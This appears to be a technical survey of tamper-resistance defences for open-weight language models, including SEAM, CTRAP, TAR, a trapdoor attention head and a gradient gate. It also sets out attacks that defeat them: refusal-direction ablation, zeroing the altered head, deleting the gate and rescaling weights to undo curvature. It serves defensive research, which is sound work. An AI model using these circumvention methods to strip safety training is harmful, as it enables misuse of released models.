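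The inner loop, the simulated attackers and the outer loop's loss exist only during development and aren't released with the model. The user downloads weights in the usual format and runs them with the usual code. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for example, the defence starts as a small set of additional weights, which the developer merges into the main ones before release. An attacker then can't remove the defence by discarding the additional weights, because they no longer exist separately.

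The released model therefore has no reference value for an attacker to replace, no branch to patch out, and no way to detect an attack, though Henderson and colleagues suggest that future work might hide triggers in a network's architecture. Unlike the bytes that a guard reads, any weight in a TAR model can change without triggering a response. Whether the resulting model is useful to the attacker depends on where the new weights lie in the loss landscape. The developer has shaped that landscape only around the paths that the simulated attacks took, and as far beyond them as the effect happens to spread.

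*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and similarly argues that each one assumes limits on the attacker that nothing enforces after release. The developer has to settle on the weights first, and the attacker can then study them and decide how to train and for how long. The survey classes MLAC and TAR among the "look-ahead" defences, which train against a simulated future attacker.

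No code chooses how the model responds to an attack, so an attack can also have effects that the developer didn't aim for. Tamirisa and colleagues noticed that when TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, the model's general knowledge was also low. They considered this acceptable because they saw preserving the model's abilities as the attacker's responsibility. Other researchers have designed defences to cause this loss deliberately.

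## How can harmful training be made to ruin the model?

An attacker can fine-tune a language model to relearn dangerous knowledge that its developer removed, because the model still writes well and learns quickly from examples. Yi and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama 2 7B from which two "unlearning" methods had removed harmful material. When they fine-tuned these models on 500 harmful examples, both learned more slowly at first, but after about 400 steps they fitted the harmful data about as well as an undefended model. Yi and colleagues concluded that harmful training should also make the model lose its general abilities, because attackers exploit them.

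### Opposing gradients

Wang and colleagues' method, SEAM (short for "self-destructive language model"), trains the weights so that the harmful gradient and the benign gradient point in opposite directions. The harmful gradient comes from harmful questions paired with harmful answers, and the benign gradient comes from ordinary questions and answers. Harmful fine-tuning moves the weights against the harmful gradient and therefore along the benign one, which raises the loss on ordinary tasks.

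Suppose a model has two weights, a harmful gradient of (1, 0) and a benign gradient of (−0.8, 0.6). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of harmful training changes the weights by (−0.1, 0). For a small step, the change in each loss is roughly the sum of each weight's change times the matching part of the gradient:

harmful loss: 1 × (−0.1) + 0 × 0 = −0.1

benign loss: (−0.8) × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0 = +0.08

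The attacker's step lowers the harmful loss by 0.1 but raises the benign loss by 0.08. If the benign gradient were (0.8, 0.6), the same step would lower the benign loss by 0.08, and the model would improve on both tasks.

SEAM measures how opposed the gradients are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposite. In the example it is −0.8, and the attacker can avoid the damage by taking a different step of the same length. The step (−0.06, −0.08) lowers the harmful loss by 0.06 and leaves the benign loss unchanged, because 0.048 − 0.048 = 0. In general, an attacker who knows both gradients can keep √(1 − cosine²) of the progress on the harmful task without immediately damaging the model's other abilities. This share is 60% at a cosine of −0.8 and still 14% at −0.99. The cosine must be −1 for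 every small step that helps with the harmful task to hurt the ordinary ones.

The cosine also doesn't depend on the lengths of the gradients. If the benign gradient were (−0.08, 0.06), the cosine would still be −0.8, but the harmful step would raise the benign loss by only 0.008. A well-trained model usually has a fairly small benign gradient, so a single step may do little damage even when the directions are nearly opposite.

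SEAM compares the gradients only at the weights it is about to release, and both gradients change as soon as the attacker changes those weights. If the −0.8 in the example moved 0.1 closer to zero with each step, harmful training would stop raising the benign loss after eight steps, when the loss had risen by only 0.36. TAR measures its defence at several points along a simulated attack, but SEAM doesn't simulate one, so only experiments can show whether the gradients stay opposed long enough to ruin a model.

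### SEAM's three loss terms

SEAM lowers the sum of three terms:

unlearning loss + α × utility loss + β × cosine of the two gradients

The unlearning loss is the negative of the loss on harmful answers, so lowering it makes the model worse at producing them. Wang and colleagues apply a logarithm to this loss so that it doesn't overwhelm the other terms. The utility loss is the ordinary training loss on the same harmful questions, paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. The researchers set α to 1 and β to 0.01, and trained Llama 2 7B for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 ordinary ones.

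They then removed each term in turn. Without the cosine term, attacks left the model's general abilities largely intact, so this term causes the collapse. A very small weight (β) on this term isn't enough. With β at 0.0001, an attack at a learning rate of 0.0001 left the model scoring 67.5% for harmfulness and 47.3% on general ability. With β at 0.001, the same attack left it scoring zero for harmfulness and 25.1% on general ability.

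Without the unlearning term, the model still deteriorated under attack, but less. Wang and colleagues explain that unlearning makes the attacker train for more steps, and each extra step further damages the model's ordinary abilities. This fits the arithmetic above, since each step does only a little damage and many are needed to ruin the model.

Without the utility term, the model performed little better than guessing on general tasks. That is a little surprising, because the term contains only refusals and no ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues found that the term preserved general abilities better than training on ordinary answers did. They suggest that the refusals counterbalance the unlearning and keep the model's internal treatment of harmful questions stable.

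### The gradient of a gradient

To lower the cosine, the developer needs to know how both gradients would turn if the weights changed. That information is in the Hessian, a table of curvatures with an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with seven billion weights, the table would have 49 quintillion entries, too many to compute or store.

SEAM needs only the effect of moving the weights in one particular direction for each gradient. If d is that direction, H is the Hessian and g is the gradient, then for a small number ε:

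H × d ≈ (g at θ + εd − g at θ) / ε

To estimate the curvature, the developer calculates the gradient at the current weights, changes the weights slightly, calculates the gradient again and divides the difference by the size of the change. In the one-weight model with loss ½kw², k = 100 and w = 1, the gradient is 100. At w = 1.001 it is 100.1. Dividing the difference of 0.1 by 0.001 gives a curvature of 100.

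This example is exact because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a real model the curvature varies, and Wang and colleagues show that the error in SEAM's estimate is at most about

(ε/2) × (Lₐ/‖gₐ‖ + L_b/‖g_b‖)

where gₐ and g_b are the harmful and benign gradients, ‖·‖ means length, and Lₐ and L_b limit how quickly each curvature changes. A smaller ε reduces this error, but if ε is too small the two gradients are almost equal and rounding errors swamp the difference. In tests with only the cosine term, a value of 0.000001 was too small and values of 0.01 or more were too large, so they used 0.001. Including the cosine term roughly tripled the training time, which the developer pays once.

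### Weak and strong attacks

In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. Wang and colleagues varied the learning rate and repeated each attack 20 times. They used a classifier to rate how harmful the answers were, and measured general ability as the average score on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Before any attack, the undefended model scored 51.6% on these tests and the SEAM model 50.8%.

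| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | General ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

A weak attack leaves a working model that still won't help the attacker, while a strong one destroys the model before it becomes useful to them. After an attack with a learning rate of 0.00005, the SEAM model still refused to explain how to crack a computer game and suggested buying it or trying a demo. After an attack at 0.0001, it answered the same question with a jumble of "to", "the", "and" and punctuation.

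The dilemma holds only if no attack of intermediate strength restores the harmful behaviour before general abilities collapse. None of these five learning rates did so for Llama 2 7B. Adding small trainable matrices to the model, a low-compute method that had caused problems for TAR, didn't restore it either. Two attacks that added these matrices throughout the model produced harmfulness scores of 8.6% and 7.6% and left general ability at 45.3% and 43.6%.

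These results also suggest that the opposition between the gradients extends well beyond the released weights. Wang and colleagues plotted harmful and benign gradients from several parts of the model, reduced to two dimensions. In the undefended model they overlapped, whereas in the SEAM model the angles between them were consistently above 90 degrees. (An angle above 90 degrees shows only that the cosine is negative in those two dimensions, so the plots don't rule out the partial escape described above.)

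Harmless fine-tuning worked almost normally. After training on each task, the SEAM model scored 94.4% at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, against 94.0% for the undefended model, and 89.7% at sorting news articles, against 90.0%. In three groups of academic subjects, the two models scored within 1.4 percentage points of each other.

A harder test used safe answers to 2,000 questions that sound dangerous but aren't. Training on these didn't set off the collapse, though it plausibly could have because the questions resemble harmful ones. The SEAM model's general ability rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and its rate of refusing safe questions on a separate test fell from 16% to 8%.

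### Where the threshold is crossed

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10% and its general ability is above 30%. They report that none of the attacks in their main comparison compromised Llama 2 7B, but some of their other results meet the definition.

One of these comes from the test mentioned earlier, in which they trained SEAM on seven of 14 categories of harm and attacked it with the other seven. The weakest attack left harmfulness at 11.7% and general ability at 49.7%, so the model counts as compromised by their own standard, though they describe SEAM as effective in this test. The miss was narrow, and harmfulness was only 1.5% at the next higher learning rate.

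SEAM's results on other models include two more such cases. At a learning rate of 0.0001, Llama 3.2 3B scored 17.5% for harmfulness and 40.4% for general ability. At 0.00005, Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.6% and 35.5%. Stronger attacks eventually caused both models to collapse fully, so an attacker would have to find the right strength. That seems feasible for someone who can try several learning rates and test the results.

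One attack left Qwen2.5 3B with a harmfulness score of 52.5% and general ability of 25.7%, which doesn't count as a compromise under the definition because the model's abilities had collapsed. Wang and colleagues argue that even answers with high harmfulness scores contain little information, since the classifier tends to react to words such as "yes" and "sure". They support this by having GPT-4o judge the answers, but the scores they report are for Llama 2 7B, whose harmfulness on the original measure never exceeded 5.5% in that test, so it is unclear how useful the Qwen model's answers were.

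### Attacks designed around SEAM

An attacker who knows how SEAM works can adapt the attack. Wang and colleagues tested several such changes on Llama 2 7B. The learning rate was 0.00005 unless the table lists another.

| Attack | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| Also train on ordinary questions, with a weight of 0.2 | 9.4% | 44.6% |
| Also train to undo the opposition between gradients | 8.2% | 35.5% |
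| Leave layers 10 to 20 unchanged | 6.1% | 45.1% |
| Learning rate 0.000005 for 2,500 steps | 9.7% | 40.5% |
| Learning rate 0.000001 for 12,500 steps | 9.9% | 39.2% |
| Learning rate 0.000001 for 50,000 steps | 0.0% | 25.7% |

None of these crosses the threshold, but three are within a percentage point of it. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and all the scores are far below the 77.5% the standard attack achieved on the undefended model. The trend is more worrying when the attacker also trains on ordinary questions. As Wang and colleagues raised the weight on those questions from zero to 0.2, harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and general ability improved slightly. They didn't report results for higher weights, so it's unclear whether harmfulness would keep rising.

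SEAM also kept harmfulness low when harmful examples were mixed into ordinary training data. With harmful examples making up 20% of the data, the SEAM model scored 9.5% for harmfulness, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. The SEAM model kept nearly all its general ability, scoring 50.8%. It did not collapse, perhaps because the ordinary examples repaired the damage as it occurred.

The model had collapsed completely after 50,000 very small training steps, so attacking slowly did not find a less damaging path. This is good evidence that the trap extends far. Adding random noise to the attacker's gradients also made little difference.

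One attack did succeed. Researchers have found that a model's decision to refuse depends largely on a single direction in its internal activations, and an attacker can edit the weights to remove that direction without any fine-tuning. This worked on 99% of attempts against the undefended model and 98% against SEAM, so SEAM by itself offers almost no protection against it. When Wang and colleagues also trained the model on 500 more varied refusals, the success rate fell to 36%. That extra training makes refusals harder to remove, but it does not rely on opposing gradients.

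Wang and colleagues ran all these tests on their own defence. Their list of future work includes attacks that pursue a particular harmful task while preserving the model's general abilities. Other researchers have since tested SEAM, as a later section describes.

### Restoring a collapsed model

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a model that had collapsed to 24.5% on general ability by training it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes. Its score rose to 25.5% with ordinary examples, 24.9% with harmful ones and 25.8% with an even mixture, compared with 51.6% for the original model. Harmfulness stayed at or near zero.

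They estimate that this repair took 50 times as much compute as the attack, but the settings they describe imply about 500 times, since the repair processed 500,000 training examples, counting repeats, and the attack processed 1,000. The repair still failed, so the collapse evidently does more than mask the model's abilities with a bad habit that a little training could correct. All three repairs used the same learning rate and basic method, so they don't establish that repair would take as much compute as training a new model, which Wang and colleagues suggest is possible.

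### CTRAP's repeated word

SEAM doesn't specify what a ruined model should write, whereas CTRAP makes it repeat the word "error". To do this, Yi and colleagues define a collapse loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "error" at each position in ordinary conversations. A low collapse loss means that the model is useless. The loss is about 0.11 if the probability is 0.9 at every position, and 13.8 if it is one in a million.

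The developer wants the released model to be useful and a harmfully trained one to be useless, so CTRAP measures the collapse loss one step into an attack. It calculates the harmful gradient at the current weights θ, takes a step against it to reach θ′, and lowers this total:

ordinary alignment loss at θ + λ × collapse loss at θ′

The alignment data include both refusals and helpful conversations, which keep the model working at θ. Like TAR, CTRAP trains against a simulated attack, but it simulates only one step, and the size of that step affects how well the defense works. In one series of tests, the harmfulness score after an attack was 2.2% with a step size of 0.1, compared with 12.2% at 0.01 and 10.5% at 1.

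In their 2025 preprint, Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP on Gemma 2 9B with between 100 and 500 harmful examples. The undefended model's harmfulness rose from 7.1% to 65.5% over this range. With CTRAP, harmfulness was 2.7% at 100 examples, 2.5% at 300 and 11.3% at 500. CTRAP's average over the five attacks was 5.2%, compared with 32.0% for the best of the other defences tested. CTRAP also lowered the average on Qwen2 7B (1.5%, against 22.4% undefended) and Llama 2 7B (10.4%, against 34.2%). It hardly affected harmless fine-tuning, and average accuracy on maths problems was 40.7% both with and without it.

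For example, when asked for the worst curse words in the United States, the collapsed model began its answer with "There are no" and then repeated "error" hundreds of times. In describing the training curves, Yi and colleagues write that the collapse loss rises during harmful fine-tuning, and they take this as a sign that the trap is working. But by their own formula, the loss should fall as the model becomes more likely to write "error".

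CTRAP's tests assume a weaker attacker than SEAM's, because a company does the fine-tuning for its customers. The tests all used a learning rate of 0.00001, but someone with the weights could choose another rate or stop training early. SEAM's results changed so much with the learning rate that CTRAP's figures are weak evidence of how well it would protect an open-weight model.

*Antibody* (2026) uses the same look-ahead step as CTRAP, but it trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests after the simulated attack rather than to lose the ability to answer anything.

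### SDD's irrelevant answers

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to cause a collapse without calculating how the model will respond to an attack. Their method, Self-Degraded Defense (*SDD*), trains a model to respond to harmful questions with good but unrelated answers. A request for advice on cyberbullying a child, for example, gets a short biography of J.K. Rowling. They paired about 8,000 harmful questions with answers picked at random from ordinary training data, and replaced any answer that was too similar in meaning to the question. The rest is ordinary fine-tuning, so the method is much simpler than SEAM or CTRAP.

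The reasoning is that harmful fine-tuning makes the attacker's answer more likely and the model's original answer less likely. If the original answer is a refusal, the attacker loses only the refusal. But if it is a well-written passage about an author or about making coffee, the training suppresses the kind of text that a capable model produces, which should harm the model's general ability.

After harmful fine-tuning on 100 examples, 80.0% of the answers from an ordinary Llama 2 7B chat model received the highest harmfulness rating, compared with none from the SDD model. Some of the SDD model's answers may still have been harmful, since this measure counts only the top rating. The average harmfulness score was 1.57 with SDD and 4.54 without it. Before the attack, SDD's average was worse, at 2.14 against 1.06, because the ordinary model refused harmful questions while the SDD model gave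 irrelevant answers. A variant that states a refusal before its irrelevant answer refused more often and resisted attacks about as well.

Harmful training sharply reduced the SDD model's general ability. Its score fell from 47.0% to 29.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 33.0% to 13.8% on a test of elementary science. Harmless fine-tuning raised both scores slightly. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary model given the same harmful training, so it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to SDD. SDD probably caused most of it, because harmful fine-tuning barely affected the general ability of an undefended Llama 2 7B in Wang and colleagues' tests, although those tests used different training data and settings.

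The explanation is less convincing than the results. Chen and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of how a network uses features of its input, that harmful training can reduce general ability under certain conditions, but they don't prove that SDD creates those conditions. Refusals are also fluent text, and attackers routinely train models out of them without destroying their other abilities. SDD's answers cover many more subjects, which may be why losing them does more damage. But unlike SEAM's and CTRAP's training, SDD's doesn't directly measure or reward the collapse it is supposed to cause.

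## Is there a sharp line between having a detector and having none?

An ordinary guard performs a comparison and sits at a specific address in the program, while the defence in a model trained with TAR or SEAM does neither. Several methods fall between these two cases. Some programs fail after tampering without comparing anything, and some protected models contain a distinct part that an attacker could find and remove.

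### Hashing a program's behaviour

In *Oblivious hashing*, Chen, Venkatesan and colleagues (2002) propose adding instructions that compute a hash from the values a program produces as it runs. This check doesn't read the program's code.

Suppose a program sets x to 5, multiplies it by 3 and adds 4, so x is 5, then 15, then 19. After each step, an extra instruction multiplies a running hash by 3 and adds x, which gives 5, then 30, then 109. If an attacker changes the program to multiply x by 2 instead, x becomes 10 and then 14, and the hash ends at 89.

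*Practical Integrity Protection with Oblivious Hashing* points out that this kind of check is harder to find because it doesn't read code in memory. The hash also responds to different edits than a checksum does. If someone replaces "x × 3" with "x + x + x", the bytes change and a checksum probably would too, but the hash is still 109.

The main drawback is that the method can't cover instructions whose results depend on unpredictable input, because the developer has to know the correct hash in advance. This is a problem for a licence check, which depends on the key the user types. *Integrity ordainment and ascertainment of computer-executable instructions* (Sinha, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2008), a patent from the same six inventors, describes running part of a program on specified inputs, hashing a record of how its data change, and comparing the result with the hash from an unaltered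 copy. For instance, a program could call its own licence check with a key known to be wrong. If an attacker had changed the "jump if equal" to "jump always", the program would accept the key and the hash would not match.

In one version of the patented method, another computer requests the hash over a network and makes the comparison. The attacker can't patch that comparison, but they could keep an unaltered copy of the program and run it to produce the correct hash.

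If the comparison is in the program itself, an attacker who finds it can patch it out. *Towards integral binary execution* (Jacob, Jakubowski and Venkatesan, 2007) implements oblivious hashing with overlapping instructions, in which the same bytes form different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading, so an edit to one instruction can alter another. *Iterated Transformations and Quantitative Metrics* suggests applying oblivious hashing repeatedly, so that a second round also covers the code that the first round added. Both ideas make the check harder to separate from the program, but it still consists of instructions at particular addresses.

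### Values computed from the code

A program can also use a checksum without comparing it to an expected value. Suppose a program should print 20 lines on each page. Instead of storing 20, the developer has the program compute 74 minus the checksum of the four bytes 12, 7, 30 and 5. The checksum is 54, so the result is 20. If an attacker changes the 7 to a 9, the checksum becomes 56, and the program silently prints 18 lines on each page.

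The subtraction both detects the change and causes the failure, so there is no branch an attacker could edit to make the program ignore the result.

Chang and Atallah's sample guard has no comparison either, but an attacker can delete it because its arithmetic cancels out in an unaltered program. Deleting "74 minus the checksum" would remove a number the program needs, so the attacker has to find the correct value, 20, and put it in place of the expression. This isn't difficult for someone who can run the original program in a debugger and read the result, but the attacker has to find every value the developer has protected and repeat the step for each.

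The developer can derive a decryption key in the same way. For example, the "jump if equal" instruction begins with the byte 116 (74 in hexadecimal). The developer could store 170 instead and have the program subtract the checksum just before it reaches that instruction. Subtracting the correct checksum of 54 gives 116, but subtracting 56 gives 114, which the processor reads as "jump if below", a different valid instruction. Proper encryption would cover a whole block of code, and decrypting it with the wrong key would produce nonsense. But the program has to decrypt the block to run it, so an attacker can copy the decrypted instructions from memory during an unaltered run.

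These programs have no comparison to delete, yet an attacker can still strip the defence because the expression sits at an address.

### A trap in one attention head

Some defences for AI models also have a definite location. In *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor*, Katz, Alon and colleagues (2026) alter a small part of a finished model so that harmful requests cause a numerical error. They call the method Self-Destruct, but it has little in common with the self-destructing models described earlier.

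A language model calculates how much each word fragment should draw on others by multiplying two vectors, called a query and a key. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel. In BF16, the number format Katz and colleagues used, the largest finite value is about 3.39 × 10³⁸. A larger result becomes infinity, and further arithmetic with infinity tends to give "not a number". That value spreads through the remaining layers until the model can't select a next word.

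To set the trap, Katz and colleagues recorded the model's activations on 500 harmless and 260 harmful prompts. They looked for directions in which the harmless activations have almost no component, and kept the directions in which the harmful activations have the largest components. They then multiplied these directions by a huge factor and added them to the weights that compute the query and key in one attention head.

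Suppose activations have two dimensions, and harmless prompts give (3, 0) while harmful ones give (2, 1). The trap multiplies the second number by 2 × 10¹⁹ and adds the result to both the query and the key. This adds zero for a harmless prompt and 2 × 10¹⁹ for a harmful one, so the harmful prompt's query and key have a product of about 4 × 10³⁸, which is over the limit.

The limit of the number format acts as a threshold, even though the weights contain no instruction that compares anything. The developer decides which prompts will exceed that limit. In another test, Katz and colleagues calibrated the trap to the passcode "CRASH THE SYSTEM" in otherwise harmless prompts. The trap distinguished prompts with the passcode from those without it almost perfectly.

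Katz and colleagues compared Self-Destruct on ten models with several other jailbreak defences that rely on the model alone. Self-Destruct let the fewest attacks through in every model except the smallest Llama, and it hardly changed accuracy on ordinary questions.

The trap also prevents fine-tuning, even on harmless data that doesn't trigger it in normal use. Katz and colleagues tried different batch sizes, optimisers and graphics cards, and every run produced invalid gradients from the first step. They count this as robustness, though it would suit only a model that nobody is supposed to modify.

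The trap is also very easy to find. Katz and colleagues note that ordinary weights in models such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 have at most two digits before the decimal point, so a search for weights above 100,000 would reveal the altered head. An attacker could then set those weights to zero. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims about fine-tuning to attackers who don't know about the defence or don't control the model. The attacker would probably lose little by disabling one head among hundreds. (They couldn't recover its original weights from the file, because BF16 keeps only two or three significant digits and adding such a large number to a weight erases it. They could copy the head from an unprotected release of the same model, if there is one.)

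### A gate for gradients

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to putting an ordinary guard inside a model. Training computes gradients from the last layer back to the first, so a layer that passes no gradient back stops every earlier layer from learning. The paper's Unidirectional Safety Gate is meant to block gradients only for harmful training examples, while leaving the model's answers unchanged.

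Before release, the developer finds directions in which the activations of harmful examples have almost no component. For each new training example, the gate then calculates:

ratio = length of the activations' component in those directions ÷ total length of the activations

The gate sets the gradient to zero if the ratio is at or below a fixed threshold. Huang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0036 in one setting. If the activations have a total length of 100 and a component of 0.2, the ratio is 0.002 and the gate blocks the gradient. If the component is 1, the ratio is 0.01 and the gradient passes.

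The paper presents the gate as two layers. One rescales the activations by a number close to zero for harmful examples, which shrinks the gradient, and the other reverses the rescaling so that the model's outputs stay the same. In practice the explicit threshold does the blocking, although Huang and colleagues credit the first layer. The two layers can't block anything by themselves, because if together they return every input unchanged, they also return every gradient unchanged. For example, a layer that cubes its input has a gradient of only 0.0003 at 0.01, but a cube-root layer after it has a gradient of about 3,333 at the cubed value, and the product is 1. The gate therefore compares activations with a stored reference value, as a guard does with bytes.

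An attacker can remove the threshold rule as they would a guard, and perhaps more easily, because it acts only during training and whoever holds the weights controls the training code. Removing the gate wouldn't damage the model either. On 500 ordinary inputs, the layer that reverses the rescaling recovered the original activations so closely that the model's top prediction for the next word fragment never changed.

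Huang and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model. They assume a release in which most weights are open but the developer protects the gate, for example by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computation, and they argue that removing the gate would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. This argument depends on protection they have only begun to develop. Their preliminary approach trains one block of the network to imitate the combined computation of part of the gate and the block that follows the gate. In the main experiments, the gate comes after the last such block, so there would be no later one to merge it with.

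With the gate in place, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had no measurable effect in any of six settings. In one of them, the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 1%, compared with 74% for the same model without a defence. The test favoured the defence, because the developers set the threshold high enough to block every harmful example they held, and the simulated attacker used examples from that collection. The attacker also trained only layers before the gate, and not the final layer, which turns activations into words. That layer comes after the gate and could still learn.

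The gate sometimes blocks harmless data too. All the safe examples passed in four settings, but in the two hardest only 79% and 69% did. Further training can also wear the gate away without anyone touching it. Huang and colleagues continued training one protected model on data they describe as benign but unlike the data used for calibration:

| Learning rate | Safe examples that pass | Harmful examples blocked |
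|---|---|---|
| No further training | 79% | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 78% | 100% |
| 0.00004 | 59% | 100% |
| 0.0003 | 100% | 0% |

At the highest rate, the test was still there and the threshold hadn't changed, but the activations had moved so far that every harmful example passed.

Henderson and colleagues suggested in 2023 that future work might add "concealed architectural changes that hide self-destruct triggers in the network". Neither of these defences is well concealed, because one has enormous weights among small ones and the other is an extra layer. Hiding a change to the architecture would be difficult, because an open-weight model's code is short and users need it to run the model. If someone managed it, attackers would again have to search for guards.

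### Three questions

Asking whether a defence has a detector combines several questions. It is more useful to ask whether it makes a test, whether it sits at a particular place, and what it responds to. This is how the methods compare:

| Method | Is there a test? | Is there a place? | What does it respond to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guard | Usually, a checksum against a stored value | Yes, an address in the program | Changes to the bytes it reads |
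| Oblivious hashing | Yes, a hash of the program's behaviour | Yes, though spread through the code | Changes to the values it hashes |
| Value or key computed from code | No | Yes, the address of the expression | Changes to the bytes it reads |
| Self-Destruct | No explicit one, but overflow acts as a threshold | Yes, one attention head | Prompts that resemble the harmful ones used for calibration, and any fine-tuning |
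| Unidirectional Safety Gate | Yes, a ratio against a threshold | Yes, an inserted layer | Training examples that resemble the developer's harmful ones |
| Layers inserted to raise curvature | No | Yes, the inserted layers | Training steps too large for the curvature |
| MLAC and TAR | No | No single place | Training similar to the simulated attacks |
| SEAM and CTRAP | No | No single place | Training that follows the harmful gradient |

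A defence can be in a specific place without containing a test, as the value computed from code shows. The place matters more to an attacker who wants to remove the defence. A test is a convenient branch to change, but without one the attacker can still replace the expression, zero the attention head or delete the layer. MLAC, TAR, SEAM and CTRAP have no such part to remove, so they differ from the other defences in the table in more than lacking a test. Their defence isn't necessarily permanent, though, because an attacker can also change all the weights at once.

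### Harmless changes

A checksum reacts to harmless edits too, which suits a program whose users have no reason to edit it. The same trigger would be a poor fit for an open-weight model, even if there were somewhere to put it, because one step of ordinary fine-tuning can change almost every weight, and so can rounding the weights to fit the model on a laptop. Self-Destruct has much the same problem, since a hospital that wanted to train a protected model on its own records would first have to remove the protection.

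A shaped landscape has to distinguish between kinds of training, and it can do so only by the direction in which the weights move, not by what the data mean. Suppose the loss on ordinary tasks rises by 50a² + 0.5b², where a is how far the weights move in the direction the developer trained against and b is how far they move in another. A move of 0.2 raises the loss by 2 in the first direction but by only 0.02 in the second. The model therefore keeps working if customer-service training moves the weights in the second direction, and also if an attacker finds harmful data that moves them the same way.

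Henderson and colleagues point out that deciding in advance what counts as harmful requires a normative judgement, which can carry the developer's biases, and that collecting examples of harmful content has its own risks. A developer who uses a checksum has to choose which bytes to protect but doesn't need a definition of harm.

A shaped landscape can miss harmful training, as PATCHER did with one dataset, or interfere with harmless training that resembles it. SEAM passed its developers' tests for such interference, but Henderson and colleagues left open whether a model trained with MLAC could still learn useful tasks other than the one in its defensive training.

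It is also much harder to find out what a shaped landscape covers. A developer can list the addresses that a guard reads and change one byte at each to see whether the checksum changes. A model with billions of weights has no comparable list, so the developer can only try particular datasets and training settings, and the model may respond quite differently to untested ones.

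## Can the shape of a loss landscape be undone?

An attacker can patch out a guard by changing a few bytes. TAR and SEAM leave no separate part in a model's weights to remove, so an attacker would have to find different weights that give the same answers but respond to training as an ordinary model's would. Such weights may well exist, since models that compute the same function can have very different loss landscapes around their weights. The practical question is whether an attacker can find them with much less compute than training a new model would take. That question now has a fairly precise answer for defences that work by making the landscape steep.

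### One weight, written in two ways

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss on the attacker's task is ½λ(w − 1)², which has its minimum at w = 1 and curvature λ. As in the earlier one-weight model, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so training converges only if η is below 2/λ.

With λ = 1 and η = 0.5, the distance between w and the target halves at every step. With λ = 10,000 and the same learning rate, the distance grows 4,999-fold at every step, and w jumps from one side of the target to the other. A developer who could raise λ from 1 to 10,000 without changing what the model does would seem to have a good defence.

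But the attacker can write w as u/100 and train u instead. The loss is then ½(u − 100)², which has a curvature of 1. Starting from 0, u moves to 50, 75 and 87.5, so w moves to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The model gives the same answers at u = 50 as at w = 0.5, and training works again.

If the model had only one weight, the attacker could get the same steps by keeping w and lowering the learning rate to 0.00005. Lowering the rate is not enough if the model has a second weight whose curvature is 1. A learning rate of 0.0001 suits the first weight, but the second then needs about 6,900 steps to cover half the distance to its target. Rescaling only the first weight lets both converge at a learning rate of 0.5.

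### Curvature depends on the parameterisation

Curvature therefore belongs to the way a function is written down, and the same function can have a steep landscape or a gentle one. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, made this point in a debate about something else. Many researchers suspected that models do better on new data when training ends in a flat part of the landscape. Dinh and colleagues objected that flatness can change while the model's predictions stay the same. At a minimum, a change of variable from w to u has this effect:

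new curvature = old curvature × (dw/du)²

In the example, dw/du is 1/100, so the new curvature is 10,000 × (1/100)² = 1. With many weights, the derivative becomes a matrix that multiplies the Hessian on both sides.

In common kinds of network, one can change the curvature without introducing new variables. For example, a tiny network that computes b × max(0, a × x) gives the same output for every input with a = 1 and b = 1 as it does with a = 100 and b = 0.01. If the input is 1 and the correct output is 1, the curvature with respect to b is a², so switching to the second setting raises it from 1 to 10,000. Dinh and colleagues prove that in networks of this type with one hidden layer, any minimum with nonzero curvature has an equivalent minimum whose largest curvature exceeds any chosen number.

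Some quantities stay fixed when weights are rescaled. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights. At the minimum of the one-weight example, this gives 10,000 × 1² for w and 1 × 100² for u, which are equal. Such a measure is suitable for predicting how a model handles new data, since that depends only on the function. An attacker can't use it to determine whether a given learning rate will work, because ordinary gradient descent behaves very differently on w and u.

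### Why treat the defence as a matter of speed?

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this freedom to build a defence, then show how such defences can fail. They observe that existing methods for resisting harmful fine-tuning come with no guarantees. Optimisation theory does provide guarantees about how many steps training needs, so they restate the developer's aim as maximising the number of steps an attacker needs to get a harmful model that still works.

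For a bowl-shaped loss, the best possible method that uses only gradients gets within ε of the lowest loss after about

√(2LD²/ε)

steps, where L is an upper limit on the curvature and D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. If L rises 10,000-fold, the guaranteed number of steps rises 100-fold.

According to the theory, a developer could slow an attacker down in three ways. The first is to place the weights in a bad local minimum, where gradient descent gets stuck, but such minima are rare in large networks and very hard to find, and an attacker can escape one by adding noise to the training steps. The second is to increase D, but a pretrained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks, and attempts to move it away have not worked well. Because of these problems, the remaining option is to raise L.

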